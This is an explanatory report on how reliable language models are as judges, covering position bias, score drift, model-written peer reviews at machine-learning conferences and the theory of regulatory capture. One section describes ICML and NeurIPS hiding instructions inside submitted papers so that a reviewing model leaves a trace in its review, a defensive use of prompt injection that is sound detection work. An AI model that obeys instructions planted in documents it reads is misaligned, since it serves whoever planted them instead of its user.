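*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Its main result was that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This encouraged people to use models as judges.

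In an early swap test from the same paper, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First answer both times | Second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

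Claude v1 mostly chose whichever answer was labeled "Assistant A", rather than whichever came first. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, it chose the first answer in both orderings for only 11.2% of pairs and the second answer in both orderings for 28.7%.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed how much a fixed order can distort a ranking. The study compared Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order affect them.

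The effect depended heavily on how close the answers were in quality. GPT-4 reversed 46.3% of its verdicts between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but only 5.0% between Vicuna and the much weaker Alpaca-13B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey citing later research, also describes position bias as strongest when the quality gap is small.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

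Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in March and April 2026. In *Reliability without Validity*, they report the size of the lean but not its direction.

| Judge | Released | Lean toward one place (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
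| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

By the same measure, GPT-4 scored 12.5 points and Claude v1 scored 37.5 in Zheng and colleagues' results. Most judges since then have clearly done better, although the 2023 test was harder because its answers were nearly alike. Newer models are not always less biased by order, since GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o.

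Reversal rates are less encouraging. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 6.1% of its verdicts on RewardBench and 9.7% on JudgeBench, two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4's rate was already down to 5.0% on an easy pairing in 2023.

The effect is still large when the answers are similar. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test about advertising in chatbots' responses, judges compared two versions of one response on several criteria. Swapping the order of the versions changed 21% to 28% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on average, 27% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's. On one criterion, the rates for all three were between 38% and 52%. These figures include changes to or from a tie, so they are higher than the share of verdicts that switched from one version to the other.

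Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no lean in one test but changed nearly a third of its verdicts in another. Some of the difference is probably due to how close the answers were. Reversals in opposite directions also cancel out when the lean is calculated.

Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly preferred the second option when comparing summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which its verdict changed when the order was swapped, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one. A developer cannot assume that a judge with no position bias on chatbot answers will have none on summaries or papers.

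### Telling order from chance

Some reversals in a swap test are due to chance rather than order. If a judge that ignores order is unsure which answer is better, and chooses answer A with probability c each time, it will reverse its verdict with probability 2c(1 − c), which is at most one half. A judge that ignores the content and chooses the first answer with probability q each time will reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half.

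Awuni and colleagues applied this test to their four open models from 2024. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, too many for chance alone to explain, and the second formula gives q ≈ 0.88. Yi 1.5 reversed 53.4%, which gives q ≈ 0.63. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reversed fewer than half, so either order or chance could explain their reversals.

Most current judges are also below a half. For them, repeating the comparison in the same order shows how many verdicts change by chance. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) ran this test on the model Jev with political science questions. Jev chose the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeats, but swapping the order reversed 8.5% to 8.8% of its verdicts, so order caused most of the reversals. Jev favored the option shown second in one set of comparisons and had almost no preference for either position in the other.

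The same control can also show that chance could explain an apparent order effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. For two of them, reordering the options changed the answers about as often as repeating the question in the same order. Without the repeats, a researcher would have attributed all the changes to order.

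The effects of chance and order are hardest to separate when two answers are nearly tied. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts changed between identical runs mainly for such pairs, which are also the most sensitive to order.

### How repeatable scores are

When a judge scores a single item, there is no order to swap, but chance still affects the score. The size of this effect depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

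In October 2026, Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland tested how much models' scores vary when they review the same research paper repeatedly. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), an article on the news site Auton AI News, reports that the team had models review 200 submissions to ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, for nearly 14,000 reviews in all. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model and gave ten identical scores to 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers had all ten scores within one point of each other.

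Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, though Voss treats the 56.5% as a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet the standard for only about 57% of papers, since 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57. The standard is also easier to meet for a model that uses a narrow range of scores, and a model that gave every paper a 6 would always meet it.

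Counting identical scores can also mislead. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), each model graded the same projects three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave three identical scores to 33% of projects and GPT-6 Luna never did, yet both models' scores differed between runs by about 4 percentage points on average. Scores from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by an average of 2 points. These differences are large enough to hide real progress. When projects went through a third round of revision, 76% of the changes in Gemini's scores were smaller than its variation between runs, compared with 29% for GPT-6 Sol.

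### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as graders

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models on a longer task. AI agents had written follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, whose authors had helped set the standards that a follow-up must meet. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times, answering a long list of questions about each submission's paper, code and records. The table shows how often all four runs agreed.

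| Decision | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Pass or fail on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Single questions about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Single questions about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Claude's answers to individual questions changed less often, but its overall grade changed much more often. A paper passes only if it passes every question, so one changed answer can reverse the grade of an otherwise sound paper but has no effect on the grade of a paper that fails five other questions. Claude's changes were more often to answers that decided the grade.

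GPT-6 Astra probably looked consistent partly because it was severe. It never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, so its four runs agreed perfectly on that decision. Failing every submission without opening the files would produce the same agreement.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as their grader and checked its verdicts against the scientists' own. Its verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a submission had met its goal. But on scientific quality and impact, they agreed with only about two-thirds of the criticisms that the grader's list of questions covered.

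### What averaging removes

Averaging removes accidents because they push the score in different directions at different times. When a judge scores two items side by side, the score for one of them can be written as

s = q + b + c · o + e,

where c is the effect of place and o is +1 in first place and −1 in second, while q, b and e are again the deserved score, the constant excess and the noise. Running both orders equally often cancels c exactly. Repeated runs shrink only the noise: ten would reduce the standard deviation of Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test from 1.24 points to about 0.4.

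Judges differ widely in b. Leysen and colleagues compared the ratings that Jev and Claude Haiku gave 150 ICLR 2027 submissions when the papers stated that their authors had used no AI. Jev's mean rating was 8.43, close to acceptance, and Claude Haiku's was 3.95, a borderline rejection. Running each model a hundred times would make both means more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

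A judge can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code graded the handwritten exams of 15 university students twice. The two sets of grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, and both were too generous compared with a human grader's. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but heavily favored one position in the order. Such a bias can itself make verdicts repeatable, since a judge that always chose the first position would give the same verdict every time.

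Taking the majority vote of repeated runs can make a verdict worse. If a judge is wrong about an item 60% of the time, a majority of nine runs will be wrong about 73% of the time.

Averaging over orders also usually does little to improve accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a verdict reverses, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs averages 50% with or without the swap. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* combined both orders, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose only from 90.7% to 90.8%. Of the 18 judges tested, only Gemini 3 Flash gained significantly, by 6.1 points on JudgeBench. Using both orders does prevent either candidate from benefiting from its position, and the reversals identify close calls. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. Wang and colleagues sent the least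 stable fifth of cases to people, which raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority from 62.5% to 73.8%.

Pooling different models removes some of each model's own excess, but not the errors they share. If n judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between them, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.3, eight judges are worth 2.6 and a hundred only 3.3. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found a limit of this kind on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, and none restored independent judgment while also improving the scores.

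### Why order effects are not evidence of capture

A position effect favours an answer because of where it appears, whereas a captured checker favours a particular party. If the order is random, each party gains from the position effect as often as it loses. ChatGPT as a judge even favoured its rival Vicuna when Vicuna came second. Chance variation also does not depend on who wrote the work.

Effects of order and chance are both evidence that a judge was not diligent, because a verdict based on the merits of two answers cannot depend on which came first or on chance. How strong that evidence is depends on the pair. A reversed verdict does little harm when the answers are equally good, though a careful judge would have called a tie. If one answer is a correct proof and the other a faulty one, a reversal means that the judge did not establish which was correct.

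Someone who controls the order can still exploit a position effect. A company that knows its judge tends to pick whichever model is listed second could always list its own model second, and that model would gain unearned wins. This would be favouritism by the company, and it would not require the judge to have a relationship with anyone.

An order effect can also look like favouritism, or hide it. Awuni and colleagues found that Gemma 2 on its own disagreed with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons. This could look like an extreme bias toward its own family, but if the model was simply choosing by position, about 88% of its choices in any one order went to the first answer, whoever wrote it. Running both orders removes that effect, but pairs whose verdict changes with the order then count for neither side. With so many of these pairs, a real family preference would appear weaker than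 it was.

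## Model-written reviews at machine-learning conferences

Most of the reviews in the earlier sections came from tests in which researchers set up a model as a reviewer. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences also use models on their own initiative, sometimes against the rules. A review is model-written if a model produced the whole text, and model-assisted if a model wrote or edited only part of it. Conferences seldom have a reliable record of which reviews fall into either category, except in official trials such as AAAI's, where the organisers commissioned the model's reviews and labelled them. Researchers have had to estimate the numbers from the text or ask the reviewers.

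### How many reviews come from a model

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports a 2024 estimate by Liang and colleagues, an early one, that models could have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several major computer science conferences. They fitted a mixture of human and model writing, as Sharma and colleagues later did, but to a large body of reviews at once. This gives one share for all the text and does not identify which reviews models modified.

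The best-known figure comes from Emi's analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews, done after Graham Neubig offered a bounty on social media. Pangram's software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR later put the total number of reviews at 76,139, which would make the fully AI-generated share 20.9%.

Liang and colleagues estimated the share of review text written by models, while the 21% figure is the share of reviews written entirely by models, so the difference between them does not measure growth. If every review at a conference were one-fifth model text, Liang and colleagues' method would give 20%, but a count of fully model-written reviews would give zero.

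*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* ran a sample of 800 ICML 2026 reviews through Pangram. It classed as human-written 52.2% of the reviews under the policy that banned models and 37.0% of those under the policy that allowed limited use. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed, so about half the reviews seemed to contain some model text even under the ban. Both percentages are uncertain by about six points either way.

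### How detectors work, and why polishing confuses them

A detector is a machine-learning model trained on examples to distinguish human writing from model writing. Pangram's software splits a paper into segments and classifies each one, and the paper's score is the share of segments it classifies as AI text. At NeurIPS 2026, 273 of 969 submissions to the position paper track scored 100%. NeurIPS warns that a score of 100% means only that many parts of the paper contain substantial AI use, not that a model wrote all the text.

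For the ICLR reviews, Pangram used a newer program, EditLens, that labels each text as fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily edited by AI, or fully AI-generated. To measure false alarms, Emi ran the program on reviews for ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated.

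Those rates are very low, even allowing for Pangram's interest in selling the software, but they come from 2022 reviews, which no chatbot had written or polished. They therefore don't measure how often the program mistakes a polished human review for a fully generated one. If reviewers used a model to polish 30% of ICLR's 76,139 reviews, and a detector labelled a tenth of these as fully generated, it would mislabel about 2,280 reviews. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 on purely human reviews would add at most eight.

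Saha and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human-written reviews as model-written when a model had only polished them. At the scale of a conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations.

A better detector would not fully solve the problem, because conferences mainly want to know whose judgment a review contains, and a detector examines only its wording. Sharma and colleagues' labels had the same weakness.

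The ICLR 2026 organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely model-generated. To avoid punishing people based on a detector's result alone, the chairs weighed these flags along with other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. Requiring two detectors to agree removes the errors that only one of them makes, but it helps less if both misclassify polished text.

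ICML 2026 used a detection method that does not depend on style. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would lead a model to leave a trace in its review, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the chance of making any false accusation, across all the reviews covered by the ban, at 1 in 10,000. The trade-off is that the method mainly catches the most careless cases, in which a reviewer copies a model's output more or less directly.

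### Higher scores in model-written reviews

ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers had let models judge the papers as well as write the reviews. He argues that if reviewers had only used a model to reword their own opinions, AI-generated and human reviews would have had the same average score.

This conclusion may be right for many reviews, but the averages do not establish it. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written with a model scored about a quarter of a point higher than other reviews of the same paper, but they could not rule out that more generous reviewers are more likely to use a model. Ruling that out requires randomly assigning which reviewers may use one.

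### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned models from reviewing in 2025. For 2026, it offered a conservative policy, which kept the ban, and a permissive one, which let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish a finished review. Even under the permissive policy, reviewers could not ask a model to summarise the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

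Authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, and the rest could go to reviewers under either policy. Among the reviewers whom ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% accepted either. The reviewers who accepted either policy, along with the authors who did not insist on the ban, made random assignment possible.

The main experiment covered the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of them (1,686 papers) to the ban and kept the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* compares the two groups.

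| Outcome | Moved to the ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Decisions, scores and confidence were practically the same under the permissive policy, but reviews were about 7% longer and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length may explain part of the difference in ratings, which fell from 0.08 to 0.04 after adjusting for it. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, people also gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. If models mainly make reviews longer, area chairs may mistake the added length for more careful reviewing.

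The organisers also took reviewers who accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, scores differed by an average of only 0.002 points. The permissive group's reviews were 199 characters longer, but area chairs did not rate them higher.

### How rule-breaking dilutes the result

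The experiment compares two policies, not reviews with and without a model. Let u_P be the share of reviewers who use a model under the permissive policy, u_C the share who use one under the ban, and e the average effect of that use on a score. If the policy affects scores only through model use, the difference between the groups is

D = (u_P − u_C) · e.

D understates e because some reviewers used a model despite the ban and others did not use one when it was allowed. In the researchers' anonymous survey after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model. The difference is 0.69, so if using a model raised scores by 0.30 points, the experiment would show a rise of only 0.21.

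The survey probably overstates how much model use differed between the randomised groups. It included people who had chosen a policy because they wanted to use a model or refused to, whereas the randomised reviewers had said they would accept either policy. The researchers ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, which classed 64.6% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed under the permissive policy and 51.8% under the ban. If a model affects scores only when it contributes text, the relevant difference is 12.8 percentage points, and an effect of 0.30 points on each such review would produce a difference of only 0.04 points between the groups' average scores.

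The same formula shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. For the 940 papers, the 95% interval for D runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.69 gives an effect between −0.10 and 0.10 points, which would be small. Dividing by 0.128 gives a range from −0.52 to 0.55 points, and an effect near either end could easily decide whether a paper gets in.

The comparison of whole papers is more precise. Its means and spreads imply an interval for D of about −0.02 to 0.05, and the share of reviews that Pangram classified as AI-generated or mixed differed by 21.8 percentage points between the two groups. Together, these figures put the effect between about −0.11 and 0.23 points on ICML's six-point scale. Sharma and colleagues found an effect of a quarter of a point on ICLR's ten-point scale, which corresponds to roughly 0.14 on ICML's. That falls within the range, so both results can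 be right.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* points out that the policies did change how much reviewers used models, so rule-breaking alone cannot explain the near-zero differences. This is fair, but it applies only to reviewers whose behaviour changed. Others would have used a model under either policy, and the experiment has no comparison group for them. If the people who ignore a ban also delegate the most, the experiment cannot measure the effect of model use on the most heavily delegated reviews, which matter most here.

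Effects in opposite directions may also have cancelled out. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named in the survey, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. In Guo's tests, some 2026 model versions were far more generous than human reviewers and others far harsher. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if each version changed the scores of the papers it reviewed. Because versions differ this much, a result from reviews written in early 2026 may not hold for a conference held after the next release.

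### Three measures of the same ban

The researchers had three ways of measuring how many reviewers broke the ban, and the results are far apart.

| Measure | Under the ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions left a trace | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews |
| Reviewer reported using a model | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram found AI-generated or mixed text | 51.8% of reviews | 64.6% of reviews |

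The hidden instructions give a lower bound on model use. They detected it in only 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where nearly all reviewers said they had used a model, so the 1.5% detected under the ban must also be a small part of the total use.

The survey's 22.5% may well be too low. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and chairs answered, and the researchers excluded anyone ICML had already caught. Reviewers with ICML's Gold award for good reviewing made up 41% of the reviewers who answered, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%. People may also hesitate to admit breaking a rule, even anonymously.

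Pangram's 51.8% may overstate rule-breaking. The ban exempted inadvertent use of models in tools such as grammar checkers, which could leave some AI text in an honest review. Under the permissive policy, Pangram's figure is lower than the survey's, as expected, because a reviewer who only asks a chatbot to explain a theorem leaves no model text in the review.

Some reviewers broke the permissive policy too. In the survey, 36.5% of those under it reported at least one use that it prohibited. About 24% had asked a model to help them think of feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention.

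### A model that reviews the review

ICLR tried a narrower use of models in 2025. Reviewers wrote their own reviews, and a model then sent some of them optional suggestions for improving the text. Thakkar and colleagues assigned the feedback at random across more than 20,000 reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative.

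A preference for length among the judges could explain some of that result, as at ICML. But the design has an advantage over both of ICML's policies, because the reviewer must write down their own opinion before the model contributes anything. The model can still influence the final text, but a reviewer who has not read the paper cannot get a first draft from it.

### Where conferences draw the line

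Conferences have different rules on what reviewers may use a model for, and those rules have not all changed in the same direction. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* notes that AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, allowed language edits in 2025 and banned all model use in 2026. ICML relaxed its total ban over the same period. The table compares the rules at the three largest machine-learning conferences.

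| Conference | Rule for reviewers |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026, conservative | No use of models |
| ICML 2026, permissive | Help with understanding and polishing, but not with judging |
| ICLR 2026 | Use allowed if the reviewer discloses it and takes responsibility |
| ICLR 2027 | Limited use, with the reviewer's own original assessment attached |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No uploading of papers to chatbots; background research allowed |
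| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | No use of models |

NeurIPS bases its main rule on confidentiality, since a reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper shares it with a third party. NeurIPS is also running an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers, for each paper, to work alone, with a model that comes with little guidance, or with a model that comes with more structured guidance. The model runs inside the conference's own reviewing site. NeurIPS bans model use completely in the evaluations and datasets track, partly because good practice is still developing.

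ICLR 2027 has the rule that comes closest to checking whose judgment a review contains. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment of the paper and their exchanges with the model. The paper's authors do not see this material, but senior chairs can compare it with the final review, and a large mismatch counts as misrepresentation.

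For a polished review, the reviewer's original notes are better evidence than a detector's score. If the reviewer noted a gap in a proof and the final review makes the same point in better English, a chair can see that the criticism is the reviewer's own. If the notes contain only "fine paper" and the review lists twelve weaknesses, the weaknesses came from somewhere else. The rule still depends on honest disclosure, because a reviewer who hides all model use submits no notes. It also prohibits using a model to write the notes, but a conference would need a detector or a confession to know that someone had.

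### Penalties and the dispute over them

ICML enforced its ban by rejecting the papers of people who had broken it. The hidden instructions identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had said they preferred or would accept the ban. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because the method had flagged more than half of their reviews.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. A reciprocal reviewer is an author who had to review for the conference in return for submitting. Agarwal and colleagues first gave the number of these reviewers as 506, then corrected it to 398 on 26 March 2026. The other 108 people had also broken the ban, but they were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so their violations led to no rejections.

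The penalty was for breaking an agreement, not for writing a bad review. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who submitted a careful model-assisted review could therefore lose a paper, while one who wrote two careless paragraphs unaided would not. ICML has separate penalties for poor reviews, but they depend on someone noticing that a review is poor, which is harder to establish than a trace left by a model.

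NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions later in the year, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who thinks that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. When he noticed the instructions in a paper, he thought its authors had planted them to cheat, and he rejected the paper before learning that the conference had added them. The organisers say that when reviewers ask about the instructions, they tell them not to penalise the authors.

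Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted model output. In the ICML survey, many respondents thought that any rule on model use would be extremely hard to enforce. Some concluded that only a complete ban is defensible, since any permitted use will gradually expand. Others thought that a ban mainly punishes honest reviewers, and that conferences should judge reviews by their quality, whatever tools people used.

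### Who failed to check the paper

A person who submits a model's review without reading the paper has not been diligent, even if the review is good. They cannot know whether the model found real faults, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for King and Worthington, or gave the score it gives nearly every paper. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who points out that checking whether a model's review is right takes as much work as reviewing the paper. Much of the time a reviewer saves by delegating the whole task is therefore time they would have spent checking.

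In November 2025, ICLR told reviewers that they are responsible for any false claim or invented reference in a review they post, whether or not a model wrote the review. Reviewers who post such errors can have their own papers rejected.

Among surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who used a model, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Yet 76.3% reported spending less time. Reviewers could have checked carefully and still spent less time if the model saved work on wording or background reading, but people are poor judges of their own reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an earlier experiment in which reviewers' confidence and self-rated expertise did not correlate with the measured quality of their reviews.

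The reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use mostly said that they had too many papers and too little time, or that they were unsure what help was acceptable. Some said they had read the paper but let the model change their final judgment. The model's errors matter more in these cases, because a conscientious reviewer may lower a fair score after reading a long list of trivial weaknesses, or raise it after reading generous praise.

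Heavy workloads make it predictable that reviewers will delegate, though they do not excuse false claims in a review. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, nearly always without pay. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey who found the hidden instructions in her own NeurIPS assignments, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure. The workload depends on organisers, who decide how many papers each person must review, and on authors, who decide how many to submit.

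About half of the reviewers in the ICML survey had not used a model. Of those who explained why, 61.7% mentioned the rules, 22.2% wanted to protect their independent judgment or sense of responsibility, and 21.5% did not trust models with the task. Only 12.2% said they didn't need a model. So the rules restrain many reviewers, even though a conference can catch few of those who break them.

Using a model can also make a reviewer more diligent. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, one reviewer describes checking whether a paper's comparisons with earlier methods were fair by tracing numbers through the appendix, the supplementary material and the papers it cited. The reviewer used to skim this part when tired, but with a model's help they caught several unfair comparisons they would otherwise have missed.

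## What capture means and which of its signs reviewing models show

A reviewer is captured when they approve a paper because of a tie to its authors. This differs from carelessness, such as approving a paper without reading it. The idea comes from research on government regulators, who come under suspicion of capture when they treat an industry kindly.

### From Stigler to cultural capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation usually serves the industry it regulates, because the industry sought it for that purpose. One of his examples is the limits on truck weights that every US state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.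 Trucks do the same damage to a road in either case, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, although people now closely associate the article with the idea. According to an essay on ProMarket, he overclaimed by saying that regulation serves the industry "as a rule". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later proposed a stricter definition, which *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* describes as a high barrier. Their definition requires that regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused this.

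Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how an industry can influence its regulators without paying them. He argues that American bank regulators sided with the banks before the crisis that began in 2007 partly because they had come to see the world as bankers did. People are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from someone who is in their own group, has higher status or knows them socially. Status can influence people even when it is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" more or less at random.

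Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a visitor in 2010, thinking the visitor came from the new consumer protection agency. The visitor worked for the bank's older regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Cultural capture is hard to prove because a regulator may sincerely believe that a policy that suits the banks also suits the public. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak writes that the hard part was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) finds that scholars have substantial difficulty demonstrating capture of any kind.

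Experiments could separate the possible motives, but Kwak thinks they are unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. A researcher can't have a bank regulator decide the same case a thousand times with a different friend on the other side each time. Such experiments are much more practical with language models, because a researcher can give a model the same paper a thousand times and change only the information about its author.

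### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

One field experiment came close to doing this with people. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and the factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The other half kept the old system. For the plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

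- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. This was less than the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

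Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants in the old system. For airborne dust, the auditors had put 7% of the plants above the legal limit, while the engineers put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'.

The next table covers all the pollutants and follows from the regression that Duflo and colleagues report.

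| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| Auditor assigned and paid centrally | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The effect of the new system is the difference between the two excesses:

(84.5 − 55.7) − (66.9 − 61.5) = 23.4 points.

Subtracting twice rules out two other explanations. If the plants in one group were really cleaner, the engineers' readings would show it too. If auditors were generous to everyone, the generosity would appear in both rows and cancel out. The new system removed about 81% of the false passes.

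Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was not paying it, so the new system had not just attracted more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about high readings.

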